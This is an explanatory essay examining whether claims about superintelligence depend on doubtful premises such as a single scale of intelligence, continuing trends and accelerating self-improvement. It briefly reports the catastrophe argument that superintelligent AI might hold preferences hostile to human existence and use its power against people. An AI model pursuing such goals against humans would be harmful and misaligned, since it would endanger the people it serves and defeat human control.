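# Does the prospect of superintelligence rest on contestable assumptions?

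## What is being claimed when superintelligence is called a real prospect?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). No such intellect exists, but many AI researchers and company leaders regard one as a real and perhaps near prospect. Critics answer that it seems real only if one has already accepted several doubtful assumptions.

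The dispute has intensified because AI systems can now do a good deal of expert work. As of December 2026, the leading systems are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and can work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that AI systems have solved research problems in mathematics, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. But current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive settings, and researchers have not solved continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training ends.

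People disagree about where this record leads. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as a sign that superintelligence is on its way. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports this statement and the reply from Yann LeCun, Wang's former colleague and a Turing Award winner, that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Dedicated driving software exists, but LeCun's objection still applies because superintelligence means one system that can do nearly everything. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. Genewein and colleagues, including the DeepMind co-founder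 Shane Legg, give no date. They hold that nobody can yet reliably forecast how fast AI will improve or where it will stop, and that fast progress over a long period remains possible.

### Good's machine

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard (Good, 1962). He supposed that engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good thought an explosive development in science would follow. He was placing the lizard, the baby and Newton on a single scale of intelligence, and assuming that spending more would produce a machine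 higher on that scale.

Good's 1965 paper states the idea in the form that later writers quote. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) reprints the passage, which defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine would surpass people at it and could produce a machine better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people ever need to make. Good's sentence adds a condition that quotations often omit, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

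In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) also held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that the first one would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, which resembles the technology that now leads the field. But he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

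In the 1965 passage, the explosion starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so self-improvement is a consequence of superintelligence. In the 1962 sketch, and in the later versions that Müller describes, it starts from a machine at roughly human level, and self-improvement is how superintelligence comes about. In these versions, a doubt about self-improvement is therefore also a doubt about the whole prospect.

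### How high the bar is

Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to general wisdom and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom granted that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but he excluded them because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

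Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. The 2010 limit prevents the hypothetical experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. The definition allows the system to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A machine that outperformed every individual specialist in every field, but not the physics profession as a whole, would therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not the DeepMind group's. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about how near superintelligence is.

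Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces the term to a 1997 definition in writing on international security, under which a system qualified if it could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI, in its charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks.

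The definitions of AGI and superintelligence are far apart, but the gap may be narrower in practice because current systems already beat people at many things. Genewein and colleagues point out that the first system to reach the human median on everything else would be superhuman in many respects from the start. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and proposes keeping "ultraintelligence" for systems that can also improve their own architecture. Anyone who adopts that proposal but still treats the words as synonyms makes it true by definition that AGI and superintelligence can improve themselves.

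### Four claims under one word

A person who calls superintelligence a real prospect may be asserting any of the following.

1. Possibility: superintelligence is possible in principle.
2. Feasibility: people could build it, with knowledge and resources within their reach.
3. Timing: it could come within years.
4. Route: it would come through recursive self-improvement, that is, through AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research.

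The claim that superintelligence is possible is the weakest of these. Superintelligence could be possible but beyond human means, or within human means but never built because it costs too much or governments forbid it. Genewein and colleagues treat both cost and regulation as serious obstacles to further progress. Claims about timing need separate evidence. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and do not show when. He was arguing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, so he also needed estimates of the brain's processing power and of the growth of computer hardware.

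Good's failed forecast also shows that a prediction about when such a machine will arrive can be wrong without the machine being impossible. A reader in 1965 could have accepted Good's definition, agreed that the machine was possible, and still correctly bet against seeing one by 2000.

LeCun in effect accepts that superintelligence is possible and feasible while denying that it is near or will come in an explosion, and these views are consistent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, rejects AGI as a goal because human intelligence is itself specialised. It proposes instead AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do what humans cannot. It also insists that any goal for the field must be feasible, which implies that this one is. The goal is close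 to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though it emphasises learning a task rather than doing it straight away. Yet LeCun mocks the suggestion that superintelligence is arriving. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that outside mathematics and software today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI system. He added that AI advances gradually, in many fields at once, so no overpowering system will suddenly appear.

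The claim about the route to superintelligence is also separate from the other claims. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get there from AGI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Several could run at once. Even if self-improvement failed, millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, might still add up to superintelligence, and the group finds it hard to argue otherwise. Self-improvement could also happen without leading to superintelligence, if AI took over much of AI research and sped it up for a while but then levelled off.

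### The premises critics find

Critics repeatedly dispute four premises. These do not all support the same claim, so refuting one may leave much of the argument intact.

| Premise | What it adds | Where it bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence is a single quantity | Every mind has a place on one scale from less to more intelligent | Route, where the forecast is that "intelligence" will explode; possibility, if superintelligence just means a higher place on the scale |
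| Recent trends will continue | Growth in computing power and efficiency goes on, and ability grows with it | Timing; feasibility only in part |
| Self-improvement accelerates | Each round of AI research makes the next round faster or larger | Route; timing too, when a near date depends on it |
| Intelligence brings power | A more capable mind can get its way in the world | None of the four; it bears on what would happen afterwards |

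Müller objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity, and says that neither discusses intelligence at any length. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why this matters for the route claim. A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time. If minds have no linear ordering, there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis, and whatever is growing exponentially is not intelligence. They doubt that AI will become superintelligent across the board, and expect it to be superhuman at a great deal but poor at some things that people find easy.

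The premise about trends mainly supports claims about timing. If growth in computing power stopped tomorrow, forecasts of superintelligence within a few years would lose much of their support, but the claim that it is possible would lose none. Feasibility falls between the two, because a long stall would be evidence that present methods fall short but only weak evidence that every other method would.

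The power premise supports none of the four claims, which may seem odd given how much of the public argument depends on it. It enters one step later, in the argument for catastrophe. As Müller lays that argument out, superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence, and their superior intelligence would give them the power to act on those preferences. Someone can accept all four claims and still dispute that superior intelligence would give them that power. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, yet describe it as neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun professes "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei "deluded". The first remark is about consequences, so it doesn't by itself show whether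 LeCun thinks superintelligence is possible.

### Meaning, fact and value

An assumption can be contestable because of what a word means, what will happen, or whose values and interests the wording reflects. OpenAI's definition of AGI raises all three questions. Whether outperforming people at paid work amounts to general intelligence is a conceptual question that no experiment will answer. Whether and when such systems will appear is an empirical question, and OpenAI calls the timeline uncertain in its charter. The choice of economic value as the measure is political in a broad sense, because it counts the work that markets reward and leaves out other work, such as unpaid care of a relative.

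The distinction helps because critics and defenders often answer a point of one kind with a point of another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects on conceptual grounds that AGI presupposes a unified quantity that does not depend on what a mind is made of, whereas intelligence in the relevant sense requires taking part in human practices and their norms, which no amount of computing power can supply. If that is right, "intelligence" is the wrong word for what the machines have. But the same paper separates functional performance from being the same kind of thing as a human mind, and Bostrom's definition concerns performance. A system that outdid people in virtually every domain could exist whatever it was called, and would presumably have much the same effects. To refute the possibility claim on conceptual grounds, a critic has to show that the definition makes no sense, which is harder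 than showing that a term is ill chosen.

Jordan's complaint is mostly political. Cerf suggested that Jordan had long thought the concept absurd, but Jordan did not accept that word. He objects that science-fiction talk has become the dominant discourse, with bad effects on the development of technology, on young people and on how whole countries think. He could be right about this harm even if superintelligence arrived next year, and new benchmark scores would not refute him. The harm would also not be evidence about what machines will be able to do.

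The single-quantity premise is harder to classify because it is partly conceptual and partly empirical. It depends on what "more intelligent" means when two minds have different strengths, and on whether abilities rise and fall together in the machines people build.

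## Does the idea require intelligence to be a single quantity?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares minds domain by domain, so it appears to need no overall score. Critics think people still assume one when they use expressions such as "human-level" and "smarter than us", or draw graphs in which a single line rises past the human level.

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He invites readers to rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. Zoologists have many measures of particular kinds of thinking, but none that would produce such a ranking. People don't always score highest on them, either; a squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Kelly expects AI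 to produce many alien kinds of mind, each better than people at something, but he argues that "no one entity will do all we do better" because engineers cannot optimise every dimension of a design at once.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain in more detail why it is hard to rank systems by intelligence. One could divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type, score a system on each and combine the results, perhaps with a heavy penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. This might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. But someone else could divide and weight the tasks in an equally plausible way and get a very different number, and no fact would show which was right. It also isn't clear which tasks to include. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing. There is no obvious reason to group it with verbal puzzles, but leaving it out would exclude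 a large part of what brains do.

A high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine is broadly able, and mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle does not show that it is broadly stupid, just as optical illusions do not show that people are. A single absurd error would show that a machine is broadly stupid only if all abilities could be measured on a single scale.

### Bostrom's equation

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, has a narrower target. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was reviewing Bostrom's book, and he objected that it treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value" and then writes differential equations for it. The basic equation is:

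rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If engineers supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Once the system does most of its own design work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI, and intelligence grows exponentially. If the system also gets easier to improve as it gets better, growth is faster still, and in the model intelligence can reach infinity at a finite date.

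Davis expected Bostrom to call the single dimension a simplification, but he objected that the argument relies on it, and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick rise from human to superhuman intelligence. He did not explain why, but the reason is easy to find in the equation, where intelligence is both the thing that grows and the skill at designing AI that makes it grow. If intelligence is one quantity, any increase in it also improves that skill. But if it is a bundle of abilities, a system could get better at chemistry or conversation without getting any better at designing AI, and those gains would not lead to further growth.

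Davis also questioned whether distance on the scale predicts how long AI development will take. Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse. Davis agreed, but denied that AI must therefore take much longer to get from mouse to average person than from average person to Einstein. Researchers know less about the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those everyone shares, because the exceptional ones are so much rarer. The step from average person to Einstein may therefore take a long time to engineer, even though it is short on the scale.

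The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in 2015. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* collects the caveats in Bostrom's book. Bostrom describes the equations as "intended for illustration only". One of his curves goes to infinity after 18 months, but he adds that physical limits on information processing would prevent this if nothing else did first. He allows that a surface in a many-dimensional space, rather than a single number, could represent a mind's abilities. He also says that a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 might be superhumanly good at test questions and not much else.

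These passages show that Bostrom doesn't believe in a literal scale, but that doesn't answer Davis's objection, because Davis had already granted that Bostrom would disown such a scale. A reply to Davis would have to reach a conclusion similar to Bostrom's without relying on the scale.

MIRI argues by analogy with a Sumerian merchant who, shortly after the invention of writing, notices that good ideas help people find more good ideas and predicts that writing will make society's "knowledge level" rise faster and faster. No such single quantity exists, and the merchant could not have used the idea to make precise predictions. The prediction would still have been better than the common belief that things always stay the same. This is a fair defence of speaking loosely about intelligence, but not of a forecast measured in months, the part of Bostrom's case that Davis singled out.

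Ten years later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, dropped the idea of a single scale without argument. On a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer "No" and cite Davis as someone who has raised the question. (A scalar is a quantity that a single number can express.) They hold that this concession does little to weaken their case, because animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and people still far outclass chimpanzees. Both sides therefore reject the single scale, at least officially, but disagree about how much depended on it.

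### Ranking without a scale

An invented example shows what happens to the word "smarter" without a single scale of intelligence. Suppose a laboratory scores a person and two AI systems out of 100 on five tasks.

| | Person | Specialist AI | All-round AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving theorems | 40 | 95 | 60 |
| Writing software | 40 | 95 | 60 |
| Negotiating | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Driving in a strange city | 80 | 20 | 65 |
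| Repairing a house | 80 | 10 | 60 |
| Average, all tasks equal | 60 | 56 | 61 |
| Average, first two tasks count double | 54 | 67 | 61 |
| Average, last two tasks count double | 66 | 44 | 61 |

With equal weights, the all-round system comes first by a point. If theorems and software count double, the specialist wins easily. If driving and repairs count double, the person wins and the specialist comes a distant last. No one disputes the scores in the table, so more testing would not settle which comes first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about arbitrary weights is correct here, and a headline such as "AI overtakes humans" could be true or false depending on weights that aren't given in the headline.

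A third system that scores 96, 96, 70, 85 and 82 would come first under all three sets of weights, and under any others, because it has the highest score on every task. In decision theory, this relation is called dominance. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the standard definition: one action weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. If we replace states with tasks and actions with AI systems, the definition gives a sense of "more intelligent" that requires only a ranking within each task, with no common scale or scores that are comparable between tasks.

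Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is therefore too strong. His own essay contains a counterexample, a mind like a human's but faster, which he lists among the kinds that might one day exist and calls the easiest to imagine. Such a mind would match people at everything and beat them wherever time mattered. Davis remarked that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same work if its owner were willing to wait. MIRI replied that the time saved could be enormous, since artificial scientists running at a million times human speed would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI concedes that they might still have to wait for experiments. But speed is a single quantity that everyone knows how to measure, and comparing minds by speed requires no theory of intelligence.

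### Legg and Hutter's weighted sum

Before settling for dominance, one could look for non-arbitrary weights. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turns that definition into a formula.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A game of chess fits this pattern, as does almost any other task, with the reward standing for success. For an agent π in an environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of these values over every environment that a computer could simulate:

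Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally in a sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They observe that intelligence tests already reward this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that applies the razor well will tend to do well in simple environments, so the measure gives those the most weight.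 The resulting rankings are often sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and it ranks below a crude program that learns a little in almost any setting. Nobody can compute the score exactly, though, because no program can work out K for every environment.

The weights have drawn several objections. Dominitz and Manski, both economists, know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they find the word "simple" too vague to base the weights on. They also point out that averaging is only one way to judge performance under uncertainty. A cautious judge might compare worst cases instead. In the table above, the all-round system has the best worst case at 60, followed by the person at 40 and the specialist at 10. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects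 that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while performance in the few at or below 100 almost completely determines the score.

The most damaging criticism comes from a paper Hutter co-wrote. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the reference machine that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter knew this but thought it mattered little, because switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of machine can largely determine an agent's score. On a suitably chosen machine, the shortest program describes a world where one opening move leads to full reward forever and the other to none, and this world can take 99.9% of the weight. An agent's opening move then determines whether it scores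 above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. By choosing the machine in this way, Leike and Hutter can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the top score. They can also bring AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, as close as they like to zero. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

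The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but there is no accepted test of naturalness for excluding them. Requiring a machine to resemble a standard one still leaves the choice of standard open. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) therefore defines a family of intelligence measures, one for every set of non-negative weights, and treats Legg and Hutter's as the best-known member.

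The formula thus has the same problem as the five-task table, on an infinite scale. The verbal definition is less vulnerable to this problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject linear models altogether, define general intelligence in much the same way, as success with many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting. But they deny that anyone can add up the results without making an arbitrary choice.

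### Which tasks, and by how much

Dominance avoids the need to weight tasks, but it still requires a list of them, and that list cannot include every computable environment, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all of them. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both to that point, then gives full reward forever to any agent that acts as the first does and nothing to the rest. The second agent therefore cannot dominate the first, and an environment that rewards the second agent's action instead shows that the first cannot dominate the second. Even a machine that always presses the same button is undominated, because some computable environment rewards exactly that behavior.

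Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" is therefore necessary, since no superintelligence is possible without some such restriction, but it leaves open whose interest counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that people pick the tasks that people care about. Humans would do badly on a list suited to dolphins, which might include detecting electric fields in water. This is a sound criticism of the idea that "general intelligence" is a natural property of minds, but it matters less for a claim about what AI will do in human affairs, where a human list is the relevant one. According to MIRI, Bostrom cares about intelligence for its power to solve practical problems and shape the future, and the abilities he examines include strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and earning money. Someone concerned with the future of nursing would write a different list, and could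 disagree with Bostrom about whether superintelligence had arrived without either of them being mistaken.

"Virtually all" also depends on how domains are counted, and the definition gives no rule for this. On the five-task list, a system that beats people at everything except house repairs leads in 80% of the domains. If house repairs are split into plumbing, wiring, roofing, plastering and joinery, the same system leads in only four of nine. Requiring strict dominance would avoid the counting, but that standard is too demanding. People do not strictly dominate even squirrels, because squirrels do better with acorns.

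The phrase "greatly exceeds" in the definition requires more than dominance. The third system in the example dominates the person, beating them by 56 points at theorems and two at repairs, but few would call its repairs greatly superior. Judging whether one performance greatly exceeds another requires a meaningful unit within the task, such as hours taken, errors made or games won. Some tasks also leave no room for a wide margin. Nobody can be vastly better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses, for example, because the adult already never loses. A sensible reading of the definition would therefore require a wide margin only on tasks where one is possible.

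Kelly predicts that no AI will reach this standard, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Kelly argues from trade-offs that a general-purpose device cannot outperform specialised ones. Dominitz and Manski similarly quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a single best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not be the best possible at everything. A Swiss Army knife saws wood worse than a proper saw but much better than bare hands. A general system could also call on specialised programs when it needed them, as people do. Kelly has better evidence in the history of machinery, since after two centuries of industry no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. This is a real but weak precedent, because few manufacturers have had any reason to build such a machine, while several AI companies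 are trying to build an AI that outperforms people across the board.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI systems differ so much from brains in architecture and origin that their strengths and weaknesses will form unfamiliar patterns, which they call "strange intelligence", and that people will probably remain better at some things. The claim about unfamiliar patterns is persuasive and already describes current systems, but the prediction about people doesn't follow from it. A system can have very uneven abilities and still exceed people at all of them, as the third system does. Whether people remain better at some things depends on how far AI systems' weak abilities improve, and a difference in architecture is little evidence about that.

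### The jumbo jet and the tree shrew

Some defenders of the idea of superintelligence think this care over definitions misses the obvious. In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) parody the usual arguments against superintelligence. In the parody, prominent scientists have come to believe that machines may one day be as large as humans, or even larger, and the paper offers at least seven arguments that this cannot happen.

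Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use the parody against the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one scale. The group replies that size isn't well defined either. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. Measuring size by weight might give a hot air balloon a negative size, and measuring it by mass would make a black hole a millimetre across as large as a planet. Yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. In the same way, they say, there is no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

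The parody refutes one inference, from "there is no single scale" to "no comparison makes sense". The jumbo jet works as an example because it exceeds a person in length, width, height, mass and volume, and these few measures of size are uncontroversial. The snake exceeds a person on only some of them, so people can argue about whether it is larger. The parody gives no reason to expect that future AI will resemble the jet more than the snake, and Kelly would say he has always predicted AI that exceeds people in some abilities but not others. Being large also does not help an object make itself larger, so the analogy with size can support the claim that superintelligence is possible but has no bearing on an intelligence explosion, in which AI would build ever better AI.

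### From one ability to the rest

For the explosion, MIRI uses a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that replaces "intelligence" with particular abilities. People can plausibly create systems that are better at programming than they are, and those systems could create even better ones. Programming ability also plausibly goes along with various specific reasoning abilities. If so, Chalmers concludes, those reasoning abilities will explode too, unless something such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents it. MIRI finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's.

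It answers Davis's objection by splitting the two roles of intelligence in Bostrom's equation. One ability drives the process, and the others are what people care about. The simplest model has one of each. Let A be skill at AI research and B some other ability, such as treating patients, and suppose that:

dA/dt = kA

dB/dt = cA

The first equation describes the explosion, since research skill grows faster the more of it there is. In the second, research skill also improves B, and c measures how strongly. If both abilities start at 1, the solutions are A = e^(kt) and B = 1 + (c/k)(e^(kt) − 1).

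Suppose A doubles every year, so that k is about 0.69. After ten years A is 1,024. If c equals k, B is also 1,024, and the two abilities behave like the single quantity that Davis objected to. If c is zero, B is still 1, and the AI is far better at AI research but no better at treating patients than it was at the start. If c is 0.0001, B has risen to 1.15.

The last case supports sceptics less than it seems to. If A keeps doubling, B reaches about 152 after 20 years, because even a tiny share of an exponentially growing quantity eventually becomes large. In this model, each tenfold cut in c delays B by a little over three years. Weak transfer would keep B low permanently only if A stopped growing first, or if transfer got weaker as B improved. Research may also depend on B, in which case slow growth in B would slow A too. The first equation assumes that research ability keeps compounding,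 but whether it would depends on the returns to research.

In place of the premise that intelligence is a single quantity, the argument now needs the premise that gains in AI research carry over to the other abilities on the list. MIRI raises the same issue in the fourth of its five "core questions" about Bostrom's thesis, which is whether a cascade of self-improvement would also improve the abilities that people more directly care about, or leave them far behind. The transfer need not be direct. MIRI suggests that a blind AI might solve computer vision by doing the research, much as a person who cannot fly can design an aircraft.

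On some tasks, c could also be close to zero for a reason that has nothing to do with skill. Dominitz and Manski study one such case, decisions made with missing data. The main US household survey of employment had a response rate of about 67% in July 2025. If 60% of those who replied to such a survey answered yes to a question, the true figure for the whole population could be anywhere from 40% to 73%, depending on how the third who didn't reply would have answered. Neither a larger sample with the same response rate nor a cleverer analysis of the same answers would narrow that range. Only a different kind of data or a credible assumption would, and Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI of the present type will be better than people at finding such assumptions. A better researcher might still think of new data to collect, so the example doesn't prove that c is zero even here, but it does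 show that skill at improving AI doesn't automatically bring skill at finding out about the world.

Chalmers's version also keeps part of the single-quantity premise, because it needs at least one ability that systems can have more or less of. Even "programming ability" may be several abilities. MIRI notes that it might divide into searching for code that meets a requirement and testing the candidates, which could improve at different rates. The word "explosion" also has no clear meaning unless the ability has a unit. If one measure of the ability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and ranking systems from worse to better gives no reason to prefer either measure. A forecaster has to name something countable, such as the number of working programs a system produces in a day.

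### What survives without a scale

Most of the case for superintelligence does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. The claim that superintelligence is possible requires a list of domains, a way to compare performance in each, and a standard for what counts as far better. None of these requires ranking minds in general. Much the same is true of the claim that superintelligence is feasible. Kelly's trade-offs are a reason to expect that one system better than people at everything on the list would be difficult to build, but they don't show that it can't be built.

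If intelligence is many abilities rather than a single quantity, forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive can still hold, but usually with later dates. A system passes people at different tasks in different years rather than all at once, and it counts as a superintelligence only when it is far ahead of them in nearly all the domains that matter. A forecaster can use a trend in mathematics or software to estimate when systems will take the lead in those fields. Applying the same date to negotiation or house repairs requires evidence that those abilities are improving too.

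The route to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement changes most. Good's picture of a machine with the intelligence of a lizard, then a baby, then Newton, each at a price, fails as a forecast because there is no single scale for the machine to move up. An explosion in AI research ability remains conceivable. A wider explosion could conceivably follow, but only if gains in AI research ability transfer to other abilities strongly enough and soon enough. The size of c depends on how far abilities rise together in the systems that people actually build, so a definition cannot settle it.

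## Do AI systems show a general factor of ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single underlying ability, general intelligence, or g. If a single ability also drives the performance of AI systems, gains in AI research skill should carry over to other work, as an intelligence explosion across all fields would require. Researchers have repeatedly found Spearman's pattern in models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but its cause is much less clear.

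### Four tests and one factor

Suppose that many people take four tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.6. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores have a perfect rising linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) A statistician first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance, or spread, of 1, which gives the four tests a total variance of 4. The statistician then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could raise the variance. Since every pair of tests correlates equally, each test gets a weight of ½.

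The variance of this sum is made up of ¼ × 1 from each of the four tests, or 1 in all, and 2 × ¼ × 0.6 from each of the six pairs of tests, or 1.8 in all. The total is 2.8, and the four tests have a combined variance of 4, so a single number per person captures 70% of the variance in the scores. Three further sums capture 10% each.

For k tests that all correlate at r, the first factor's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%, so a share from four tests must be well above that to be meaningful. This calculation is principal component analysis, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2016) treats as pure algebra in *Factor Models*. Strict factor analysis first removes the variance specific to each test. For four tests that all correlate at 0.6, it would give the general factor 60%, while principal component analysis would give 70%. Percentages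 from studies that use different methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Thomson's independent abilities

A general factor need not come from a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1914, and Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, repeated the demonstration on a computer. He simulated 1,000 people and gave each of them 2,766 independent abilities. He then made up 11 tests, each of which added together between 232 and 882 of these abilities. Many abilities counted towards several tests. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variance in the scores, and the scores passed a standard check of whether one factor was enough. When Shalizi repeated the simulation a thousand times with new random overlaps between the tests, the factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variance.

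Nobody in the simulation had any general intelligence, and the correlations came entirely from the overlap between the tests. Shalizi doesn't offer this as a theory of how people think, and he points out that real intelligence tests fail the single-factor check that his invented ones passed. He allows that a general ability might exist, but argues that the factor is no evidence for it, because positive correlations guarantee a general factor whatever produced them.

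The difference hardly matters for predicting scores, because a sum of independent abilities can also forecast someone's next test result well. But it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to raise the scores, because improving one ability out of thousands helps only on the tests that use it.

### Language models as test-takers

*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), an early factor analysis of language models, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used far more models and found a general factor. These results conflict less than they seem to, because factors that correlate positively can themselves yield a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that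 comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and overly narrow sets of benchmarks.

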